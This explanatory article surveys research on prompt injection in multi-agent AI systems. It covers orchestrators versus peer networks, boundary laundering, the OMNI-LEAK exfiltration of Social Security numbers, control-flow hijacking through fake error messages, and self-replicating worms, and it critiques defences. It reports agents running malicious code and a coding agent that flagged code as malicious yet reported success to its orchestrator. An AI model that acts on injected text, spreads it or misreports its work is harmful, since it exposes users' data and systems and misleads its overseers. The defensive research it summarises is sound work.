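# Prompt injection in multi-agent AI systems: how far the damage spreads from an orchestrator, a worker or a peer

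## Prompt injection, orchestrators, workers and peers

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gets their own text into the model's input, and the model acts on it as though the developer or user had written it. The term dates from 2022. Against a chatbot, the usual result is a bad answer. An attack on an agent can do more harm, because an agent is a language model that carries out tasks using tools that let it, for example, read a database or send an email.

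Developers now often divide a task among several agents. In some systems, an orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks and assigns them to workers, which usually have their own tools. In a peer-to-peer system, the agents message one another directly and none is in charge. An instruction hidden in a web page, an email or a database record can enter either kind of system through one agent and cause harm through another. How far the harm spreads may depend on which agent the attacker compromises, which agents can message each other, or what each agent has permission to do. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most.

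### Why an agent obeys the wrong text

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, groups an agent's abilities into reasoning, memory, planning and tool use, which work together in a loop. At each step the agent reads the latest observation, fetches what it needs from memory, plans and picks an action. A tool executes the action, and the result goes back into memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) counts both tool calls and messages to other agents as ways of acting on the world.

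A tool is ordinary software with a name and a description, and the developer puts the description in the model's prompt. The model writes a request to run the tool, and the surrounding program runs it and pastes the result into the model's input. If the tool reads an inbox, the result includes whatever strangers have sent.

By then the model's input is a single run of text that includes the developer's rules, the user's request, the model's earlier reasoning and a stranger's email. Developers mark the parts with role tags, and the model is supposed to treat text under the tool tag as information, never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably the tags work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations.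 Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put an entire conversation under the user tag, including lines written in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifier rated those lines 85% likely to be reasoning and 2% likely to be user text, so their style had outweighed the tag.

The same measure predicts which attacks work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secret data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. This is only a correlation, but another of the researchers' tests gives stronger evidence of a cause. When they reworded forged reasoning to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The researchers attacked OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4-mini and GPT-5 models, which are no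 longer current, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to today's products.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and values separate so that the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

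### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types in the malicious text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, noting that earlier researchers had assumed the user was doing the prompting. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4, and described how the text could be placed on a web page that the model retrieves or sent by email. They also described a possible worm, in which an email assistant that both reads and sends messages could carry an injection to the next person's assistant. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

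### Who can message whom

A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Five topologies recur in the security literature. For a system of five agents with two-way links, the table gives each topology's number of links and the longest route a message may need to travel between two agents.

| Topology | Who messages whom | Links | Longest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A central agent exchanges messages with each of the others, which have no contact among themselves | 4 | 2 steps |
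| Tree | The agent at the top has agents below it, and some of those have agents below them | 4 | 3 steps |
| Chain | Each agent passes its output to the next | 4 | 4 steps |
| Ring | A chain whose last agent links back to the first | 5 | 2 steps |
| Full mesh | Every agent messages every other | 10 | 1 step |

An orchestrator normally sits at the centre of a star or the top of a tree. The names for other shapes are used less consistently. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, use "mesh" for peers that communicate without a central coordinator. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) uses it for a five-agent network in which each agent receives messages from three others, and calls the denser version "fully connected". Messages in its ring travel in one direction, so the longest route is four steps instead of two. *Topology Matters* (2025) includes a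 star whose outer agents also form a ring, so messages can bypass the hub. An injection may therefore take quite different routes in two studies of a "star" or a "mesh".

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among popular frameworks, MetaGPT arranges its agents in a chain by default, AutoGen in a tree and CAMEL in a star. It uses the term "edge agent" for an agent that interacts directly with the outside world, for instance by browsing. Hidden instructions enter the system through these agents. How they spread depends on which messages the agents send, as well as on how the agents are connected. *MESA* (2026) distinguishes the declared topology, which specifies only which messages are possible, from the messages that actually feed into the final output during a run. The declared topology can therefore include a route for an injection that no message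 takes.

### Agents called as tools, and the confused deputy

Many orchestrators call a worker the way they would call a database query. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) study this "agent-as-tool" pattern and define it as a tree of agents in which the user talks only to the root. Every other agent has exactly one parent, treats that parent as its user, and returns its answer to the parent as an ordinary tool result.

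An orchestrator's messages to its workers therefore carry more authority than their replies. A worker's reply reaches the orchestrator as tool output, which the orchestrator's model should treat as data. The orchestrator's message reaches the worker as a user's instruction, which the worker is meant to carry out. If one worker's reply contains a stranger's text and the orchestrator copies it into an instruction to another worker, the second worker receives that text with a user's authority. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering.

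In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Each rule had seemed sensible when someone added it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file.

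An agent that reads a stranger's email with its owner's permissions is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one. Hardy's compiler could be fixed by giving it a separate token for each file, which both names the file and grants the right to write to it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the model itself has no equivalent fix. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who succeeds with an injection can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

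### A system of three agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues use a small example system. It has an orchestrator with no tools of its own, a database agent that can read records, and an email agent that can send messages. Suppose the records describe job applicants, and a manager asks the system to send a colleague a summary. The orchestrator asks the database agent for the records, summarizes them, and tells the email agent to send the summary.

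| Agent | Own tool | Reach alone | Reach through the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | Nothing outside the system | Can have the records read and have messages sent |
| Database agent | Read records | Every record its permissions cover, with no way to send them out | An outgoing message, if the orchestrator passes its reply on |
| Email agent | Send messages | Any recipient, but only with text it already has | The records, once the orchestrator supplies them |

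An attacker who controlled only the database agent could read every applicant's records but could not send them out. One who controlled only the email agent could send fraudulent messages in the company's name, but would have no applicant data until the orchestrator passed some on. Stealing the records requires both tools. The orchestrator has neither, but it is the only agent that communicates with both workers.

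The database agent is the likely entry point, since an applicant may have written part of a record. Hidden text in that record has to pass through the orchestrator to reach the email agent. If the same three agents messaged one another as peers, the database agent could send the text directly to the email agent.

### Measuring the blast radius

The blast radius is everything an attacker can reach or change after compromising one agent. Researchers have measured it as the share of agents compromised, as success in triggering a privileged action, and as unauthorised disclosure of data.

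*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines blast radius as the number of compromised agents divided by the total number of agents. In its test, ten coding agents work for ten different developers, and all of them call a backend service that a malicious developer controls. The service returns error messages containing hidden instructions, in ten variants, and each agent receives one variant during its normal task. An agent counts as compromised only if it completes the unwanted action, such as installing a package that the attacker chose. The researchers ran the test 15 times per model. With GPT-5.4-mini, an average of 8.47 agents out of 10 were compromised, a blast radius of 84.7%. The average was 9.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.87 with Codestral-2508, a model specialised for code.

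The ratio measures how many agents one bad service can reach. It is not evidence of contagion, because the ten agents never message one another and each meets the malicious service separately. Fu and colleagues tested spread more directly in another experiment, in which a compromised agent copied the instruction into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file and did the same, and the relay continued through all five planned steps on each of the three models. They present this as proof that such a relay can happen, but do not estimate how often it would.

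Most benchmarks record whether an injection triggers a privileged action. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that several later studies reuse. It gives a single agent an honest user's task, such as paying a bill, in a simulated office workspace, Slack account, travel service or bank. The data that the agent's tools return contains an instruction with a different aim. A program then checks the simulated environment for signs that the attack succeeded, such as money sent to the attacker. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

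The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 629 such cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900 cases. In the original results, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents of 2024, but that figure is out of date. The benchmark's focus on single agents is a more important limit here. *When Child Inherits* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks measure whether an attacker can hijack one agent, which leaves open how a successful injection then spreads through a network.

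Disclosure is the narrowest of the measures and often the one a company's lawyers would care about. *Topology Matters* measures how much private information leaks from agents' memories under six network shapes. OMNI-LEAK is an attack on an orchestrator and its workers, also designed to cause disclosure.

The measures can give conflicting results for a single event. Suppose hidden text changes only the email agent's behaviour, and that agent sends an outsider all the applicant records the orchestrator has given it. Only a third of the agents are compromised, but the privileged action has taken place and the records have leaked. Now suppose the orchestrator and the database agent both follow the hidden text, but the email tool accepts only company addresses. Two thirds of the agents are compromised, and no record leaves the company. A high share of compromised agents is a warning sign, but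 judging the danger also requires knowing what those agents can do.

### Hidden text, malicious users and malicious agents

Studies of attacks on multi-agent systems also differ in who the attacker is. AgentDojo assumes that the user is honest, the agent starts out honest, and the attacker can only hide instructions in content the agent reads. Hagag and colleagues assume a malicious user who openly gives the system a harmful task. In one of the tests labelled "prompt injection" in *G-Safeguard* (2025), an agent is malicious from the start because its own system prompt tells it to steer the other agents towards a particular answer to a multiple-choice question.

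Some work straddles these categories. The attacker in Liang and colleagues' study plants hidden content but can also send the system ordinary queries to learn how its agents are connected. Fu and colleagues call their attack "direct" because a live service delivers it during the task, but by the usual definition it is indirect, since the text arrives in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *INFA-Guard* (2026) notes that definitions of an attacking agent vary widely, and distinguishes between agents that are malicious from the start and agents that they later infect. The distinction matters for defence, because when a defence dealt with only the original attackers, attack success was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

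Results from one of these settings do not automatically apply to another. With a malicious user, the harmful request reaches the orchestrator first and in full, so a well-trained model has a chance to refuse it before any worker acts. With hidden instructions, the orchestrator starts from an innocent request and the harmful text appears later, in a worker's input, so an orchestrator that is good at refusing malicious users may not help. The success of hidden instructions also depends heavily on the channel that carries them. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini identical malicious text through three channels. The attack worked in 8.9% of trials when the text was in a project document, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when the backend returned it in response to the agent's own failed request.

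Experiments that start with a malicious agent leave out a different part of the problem, which is whether hidden text can capture an agent in the first place. The chance that hidden text harms a whole system is roughly the chance that it captures one agent, multiplied by the chance that the captured agent then causes the harm. If hidden text captured an agent one time in ten, and a captured agent did the damage half the time, the overall risk would be one in twenty. An experiment that plants a malicious agent treats capture as certain, so it would measure a risk of one in two. Even that figure may not apply to captured agents, because an agent with a hostile system prompt pursues the attacker's goal in every round, while an agent that has only read hostile text still has its original task to do.

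## The view that losing the orchestrator does the most damage

A star or tree layout concentrates authority in one agent, the orchestrator. It receives the user's whole request and decides which workers act, in what order and on what information, while each worker sees only its own subtask. Workers obey its messages as they would a user's. In many systems the orchestrator also runs under the logged-in user's account and can reach everything that account can.

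Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, point out that the choice of worker also determines the permissions used for the task. An attacker who captures the orchestrator can therefore use every worker's tools, while capturing a worker gives access only to that worker's.

Few attackers can reach the orchestrator directly, because hidden text usually enters through a worker that browses the web or reads files. On this view, a compromised worker does serious damage mainly when its replies can change what the orchestrator does next.

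### False reports that redirect the orchestrator

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that a worker's replies can compromise an orchestrator. They distinguish the content a worker returns from its metadata, the status reports and error messages the system uses to decide its next step. An orchestrator has to respond to metadata to be useful. For example, if a worker reports that a file will not open, the orchestrator should try another way of opening it.

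The attack exploits that flexibility. A user asks the system to look at a file or web page that an attacker wrote to resemble an error message. The worker passes the false error on as its own report. In trying to fix it, the orchestrator tells another agent to run the attacker's program, which gives the attacker remote control of the computer. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking. They treat it as distinct from indirect prompt injection, but it fits Greshake and colleagues' use of that term.

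They tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. AutoGen offers several ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of progress, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The table gives success rates for an attack that began with a malicious web page, each based on roughly 60 trials.

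| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Did not run | Did not run |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The published averages for this attack range from 45% to 64%. The three AutoGen averages, published as 58%, 64% and 58%, are probably wrong, because the rates in the table average 67%, 70% and 77%. The published figures match the results of a similar attack through a local file, so the researchers seem to have swapped the two sets.

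The models were harder to fool alone than in a system. Injection templates from earlier research, which target a single agent, succeeded at most 1% of the time. When a user openly asked for malicious code, GPT-4o refused in 72% of trials and never ran any. In a system, though, other agents could still carry out a task that one agent had refused. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program, but the file-reading agent then wrote one with a warning not to run it, and the agent that executes code ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent noted that the code was malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to go ahead.

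Another Crew AI experiment gave the orchestrator and its workers different models. With GPT-4o as orchestrator, an attack through a local file succeeded 68% or 70% of the time, depending on the workers' model. With GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator, the rates were 30% and 48%. The orchestrator's model affected these rates more than the workers' model did. Triedman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, the more capable model, was better at carrying out attacks with several steps. The pattern was less clear for attacks through a web page, which succeeded more often with GPT-4o as orchestrator for one set of workers and less often for the other.

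The Round-Robin results don't fit this view well. That system has no orchestrator, yet attacks on it succeeded about as often as attacks on the two systems that have one. The attack needed an agent that believed a false report and an agent that could run code, but not a central decision-maker.

### Whether newer orchestrators still believe their workers

The four models in that study are long out of date, and so are its success rates. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with much newer models. They planted files in a document store and asked the systems questions about fictional events that the documents described. When a file contained an explicit instruction to the reader, the systems resisted it in every setting tested. Forged records without instructions were more successful.

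In one test, the store held five forged documents alongside the genuine one. Claude Opus 5, the orchestrator, adopted the false answer in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself, and in 75 of 180 when it relied on a weaker worker, Claude Haiku 4.5. It never did so when the worker was a second copy of Opus 5. The orchestrator could recognise the forgery when it opened the files, but the weaker worker left the signs of forgery out of its summary in 84 of the 180 runs. In the other 96 runs, the summary included those signs, but the orchestrator still adopted the false answer in 21.

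In a controlled comparison, models also adopted a false report 85% of the time when it came as a worker's result, but 46% of the time when the same words came from a peer. An orchestrator may therefore trust its own workers more than peers, as the view predicts. However, the harm in these tests was a wrong answer, and Wang and Mannby designed most of the forgeries so that a careful reader could catch them. Against a single forged correction notice, Codex's orchestrator was wrong in 172 of 180 runs even when it read the files itself.

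Mao and colleagues studied actions as well as answers. They built 1,890 tasks in which one of four workers had a risky goal and the other three served the user, and ran them on 16 combinations of orchestrator and supporting software. When another worker's evidence contradicted the risky worker's advice, the orchestrator still took that advice, or let the risky worker carry out the task, in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% across the systems.

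An orchestrator that often sided with the risky worker did not always cause damage. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 did so in 92.0% of these cases but had the lowest score for final harm. These experiments start with a risky worker, so they don't measure how often hidden text makes a worker risky.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports a related weakness in 78 recorded runs (53.1% of its sample), in which the orchestrator accepted a single result without checking it against another. This is weaker evidence about trust in workers because, in an example from the paper, the orchestrator skipped its planned searches and answered from memory, so there was no worker's reply to trust.

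### OMNI-LEAK, from a public table to an outside inbox

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, followed one injection through an entire system made up of an orchestrator, a database agent that turns questions into queries, and a notification agent that sends emails. The database has a public table of employees and a private table of their US Social Security numbers, which only privileged users may see.

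The attacker lacks that privilege but can get text into the public table. Naik and colleagues don't specify how, but suggest the attacker might be a junior employee or a customer whose complaint the company files automatically. The attacker then waits for a privileged user to ask a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in.

The orchestrator passes the question to the database agent, and the query returns the hidden text along with the answer. The database agent follows the text and reads the Social Security numbers from the private table. It replies to the orchestrator with the numbers and a request to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator turns that request into an instruction to the notification agent, which sends the email, so the attack meets Peters-Gill and colleagues' definition of boundary laundering.

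Access control does stop an attacker who uses the system directly. The database agent then cannot read the private table or even learn that it exists, however the attacker words the prompt. But the system grants access according to who is logged in, and during the attack that person is entitled to the data. The access check does not distinguish queries that serve the user's question from queries that serve the hidden text. Like Hardy's compiler, the database agent uses one party's authority to serve another. The control also covers only reading, so it does not limit where the orchestrator may send the numbers once they are in the database agent's reply.

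The researchers wrote two versions of each of ten attacks, one that used knowledge of the database's layout and one that did not. They tested every version with five harmless questions and three database sizes, running each combination ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

The attacks fall into four categories. Blocking attacks present the leak as a condition for continuing the task, compliance attacks cite a policy or audit, fixed-format attacks require a reply in a layout that includes the harmful step, and one attack combines all three approaches. The table gives the lowest and highest expected number of user queries per successful leak across the three databases. The last four columns break down the results for attackers who did not know the layout.

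| Model | Layout known | Layout unknown | Blocking | Compliance | Fixed format | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–9 | 6–10 | 4–5 | 9–22 | 8–25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 | 22 to no leaks | 30–50 | 150 to no leaks | 10–17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 | 75 | 9–14 | 19–25 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 500 to no leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |
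| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks | No leaks |

GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers in roughly one of every four to six queries when the attacker knew the layout. Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them and often identified the hidden text as suspicious. No category worked best on every model. These models date from 2025, so the differences between them are more informative than the rates.

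Naik and colleagues warn that even one leak in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days, which works out at one query per person per day. The estimate is pessimistic because a query counts toward the 500 only if a privileged user makes it and the answer draws on the poisoned record.

A further test combined the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1-mini. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini as the workers, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The database agent had reworded the hidden instruction in a way that obscured its purpose, and the orchestrator never received the original. With the models swapped, four of the six settings produced no leaks, and the attacker's best result was one leak in 84 queries.

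This complicates the case for the orchestrator's importance. The numbers left the company only after the orchestrator gave its instruction, so the damage depended on its authority. But its ability to spot an injection offered little protection when a weaker worker read the injected text. The orchestrator's model mattered more in the Crew AI experiment, where the attack required an orchestrator competent enough to finish several steps. OMNI-LEAK required one that could not see what its worker had read.

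### How much a compromised worker needs to know

Naik and colleagues describe a reason to expect little harm from a compromised worker. Each worker in their system operates separately and has no information about the others. The database agent has no record of the notification agent, for example, so it should lack the information needed to get data out of the company.

OMNI-LEAK succeeds because the orchestrator, unlike the workers, has information about what every worker can do. The database agent only has to return the Social Security numbers with a request to send them, and the orchestrator picks the worker with the email tool. Giving workers no information about one another therefore does not contain an attack if the orchestrator will act on their requests. Hiding the database's layout from the attacker did not help much either, since GPT-4.1-mini still leaked data once every seven to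 nine queries. The attacker must guess that the company stores Social Security numbers and that some agent can send messages, but both are easy to guess for a personnel system.

In other versions of the experiment, the attacker did not need the orchestrator. Naik and colleagues removed the notification agent and changed the attacker's goal to copying the private numbers into the public table, which a database agent could do alone with its own tools. When the attacker knew the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 copied the numbers once every 10 to 15 queries. Adding an orchestrator above it changed the rate only slightly, to once every 9 to 12 queries.

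The same model had never emailed the numbers out. Naik and colleagues suspect that its training had taught it to notice suspicious email addresses, though they did not test this. The difference in tools matters more to the question of authority. The email attack required the orchestrator because one worker could read the data and another could send it. A worker that can both read private data and put it where an attacker can see it can leak the data without steering any other agent.

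### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attacks on the orchestrator with attacks on other agents. In their system, which analyses financial documents, an orchestrator directs five agents that handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They listed 14 attack routes and tried 50 payloads on each. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

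Paul and Nandy call attacks that cascade through the orchestrator the most damaging per success, because they turn one compromised agent into a failure of the whole system. For example, an attack can make the orchestrator assign work to the wrong agent or corrupt how it combines results. These attacks succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 19% for attacks through user input, 31% for injections passed between agents and 43% for attacks through tool outputs.

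The study does not measure that last claim, which matters most for the orchestrator's importance. An attack counts as a success if a single agent oversteps its role, whatever the consequences. Paul and Nandy's reason is plausible, but it restates the argument from concentrated authority and adds no figures for money, records or agents lost.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route. Each figure therefore describes the most vulnerable model on that route, and the figures together may not describe any one system. With 50 attempts per route, a rate of 28% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

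Paul and Nandy write that the orchestrator is a target in 8 of the 14 routes, more than any other agent. Their table lists it in nine, but they may have left out the one route that also targets the code agent. Both counts reflect how they drew up their list. Three routes involve the orchestrator because it is the agent that talks to the user, and three more belong to a category they defined by the orchestrator's role.

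In this system, the orchestrator was harder to compromise than the agents that read outside material. The eight routes aimed only at the orchestrator had an average success rate of 24%, compared with 43% for the three aimed only at a named worker. The orchestrator could still be the most important agent to protect, but only if a successful attack on it does enough extra damage to offset the lower success rate.

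### Four defences, and what a signature proves

Paul and Nandy then added four defences, first one at a time and then together. Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, with a record of the agents and task it came from. Sanitisation checks each message entering or leaving an agent for format, length and signs of hidden instructions. Limited tool access gives each agent only the tools its role requires, and software outside the model enforces the limits. Anomaly detection checks for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient. The table gives the success rate of each category of attack.

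| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The starting figure is close to the average of the 14 routes, but the table's rates for the four categories with all the defences in place average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes in each. If the 4.2% is an error, it makes the defences look slightly less effective than the table does.

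A valid signature on a message proves which agent sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender was free of an attacker's influence when writing it. In OMNI-LEAK, the database agent would have signed its request to send out the Social Security numbers, the orchestrator would have signed its instruction, and both signatures would have been valid.

Signing does not prevent a compromised agent from putting instructions in its ordinary output, because the agent signs that output with a real signature. Paul and Nandy include such attacks in their list and say signing prevents them because injected text cannot forge a signature. The record of where a message came from could help if the receiver treated anything derived from outside content as untrusted, but the procedure they describe only verifies signatures and sets unsigned messages aside.

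Sanitisation inspects every message between agents for hidden instructions, yet the success rate for attacks between agents stayed at 31%. Paul and Nandy's results are the reverse of what one would expect, since a check on content should catch some of these attacks and a check on identity should miss those from a compromised sender. They do not explain why.

Limiting tool access stopped every attempt in the test to use a tool outside an agent's role, because a captured agent cannot call a tool that the software does not let it use. It left attacks between agents at 31% and reduced those through the orchestrator only to 16%, since an orchestrator can misdirect workers that are using their own tools legitimately.

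All these figures come from a fixed set of attacks. The researchers had reworked failed payloads to get past the system prompts but did not adapt them to the four defences. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the defences could do better, and cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

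## The view that peer-to-peer systems spread an injection further

A developer can install a filter at the orchestrator, keep a complete log there or cut off a worker, although the orchestrator may still let hidden text through, as it did in OMNI-LEAK. A peer-to-peer system has no central place for these controls. In a star of 50 agents, all 49 links end at the hub, whereas a full mesh of the same size has 1,225 links and each agent sees only the traffic on its own 49.

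Each agent's output is another agent's input, so a peer that acts on hidden text can pass it on in an ordinary message. If the text includes a request to forward it, the recipient may forward it too. Deleting the original web page or email then doesn't remove the copies in other agents' conversations and memories.

### Text that copies itself

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) divides self-replicating text into three parts. One gets the model to follow the text, another has it repeat the text in its output, and the third asks for a harmful act. The repetition distinguishes it from an ordinary injection, since any agent that reads the output also receives the attack.

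The worm Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988, targets email assistants that belong to different people and have no coordinator. Each assistant stores incoming mail in a database. When it drafts an email, it retrieves the stored messages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. A malicious email can therefore stay in the database until the assistant retrieves it for a draft. The model then copies the malicious text into the draft, along with private details from the user's other mail, and the recipient's assistant stores the email.

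Cohen and colleagues tested the worm only in a laboratory, on assistants they built themselves and filled with real emails from the energy company Enron. It compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model generated. Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click", but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this holds only if the application stores, retrieves and processes incoming mail automatically. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the attack on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024, and found it still worked.

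Copying also makes the worm easier to detect. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks whether a model's output is suspiciously similar to its input. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. Each assistant can run such a filter on its own output, so a system without a hub can still inspect messages.

### Prompt Infection

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave the first full account of self-replicating text among agents working on a shared task. Its first system was a chain of agents with no orchestrator. One agent read an email, PDF or web page in which the text was hidden, and later agents, such as a summariser and an editor, refined its output. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each agent saw the full message history under "global messaging" and only part of it, from the agents before it, under "local messaging".

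Lee and Tiwari compared the self-replicating attack with a version that sent the second agent an instruction without asking it to copy anything. Under global messaging, when the aim was a scam, malware or false content, the self-replicating version's success rate was 14% higher on GPT-4o and 209% higher on GPT-3.5. Local messaging cut the self-replicating version's success by about 20%, because a single agent that failed to copy the text ended the spread. The other version's success fell more, and it had difficulty spreading past two agents.

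Copying sometimes made the attack less effective. Data theft required at least three compromised agents, one to read the document, one to fetch the data and one to write code that sent the data out. In longer chains with global messaging, the version without copying did about 8% better at stealing data. Lee and Tiwari think the extra work of reproducing the text made it harder for the agents to cooperate.

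The attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5. When an attack failed, GPT-4o had ignored the hidden text in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5, which was more likely to garble the text or do nothing useful with it. As in Triedman and colleagues' Crew AI experiment, the more capable model carried out the attack more reliably once it had accepted the instructions.

In a second experiment, closer to a peer-to-peer system, between 10 and 50 GPT-4o agents lived in a simulated town and chatted in random pairs. The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and after about 10.7 turns in a town of 50, so five times as many agents took little more than twice as long. The researchers started the infection by replacing the first agent's system prompt, so the experiment did not test whether hidden text could take over that agent.

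The spread also depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's importance score. GPT-4o gave the infectious text an average score of 1.9 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. The infection took over the towns only when the researchers added wording that raised the score to 10. To spread, the text had to displace each agent's other memories as well as reach the agent through a peer.

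Lee and Tiwari proposed a defence called LLM tagging, which puts the sending agent's name before each message so that the recipient can tell it from a user's request. Tagging alone reduced attack success by only 5%. When they combined it with "marking", which uses a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's, no attack succeeded. Tagging combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request left a success rate of 3%. The perfect result may not last, because marking alone had also stopped every attack until the researchers devised a way round it, after which 76% succeeded. Like Paul and Nandy's signatures, a tag identifies only the sender of a message.

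### A million simulated agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, studied spread on a much larger scale, using an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images, and gave each agent an album of pictures. In every round the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and sent it to the other with a question, and the other answered and saved the picture. The researchers optimised one image so that agents would select it and produce a specific harmful sentence. Almost all the agents had done so within 27 to 31 rounds.

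A short equation describes the spread. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer pictures have pushed it out of the album. Only half the agents send a picture in each round, so the change in c per round is:

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts pairs in which the sender carries the image and the recipient does not, and the second counts recoveries. When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, so the infection grows only if β is greater than 2γ. It then levels off when the share of carriers reaches 1 − 2γ/β. If β were 0.8 and γ were 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents would end up as carriers. If β is 2γ or less, the infection dies out however many agents carry it at the start.

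The time to infect a given share of agents grows with the logarithm of the population. With perfect transmission and no recovery, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. Under the same equation, defenders who can push β below the threshold can contain the infection without a central checkpoint or a perfect filter.

To save computing time, Gu and colleagues started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their formula, starting from one would have added at least about 14 rounds. They did start from a single agent in smaller populations of 256 and 1,024.

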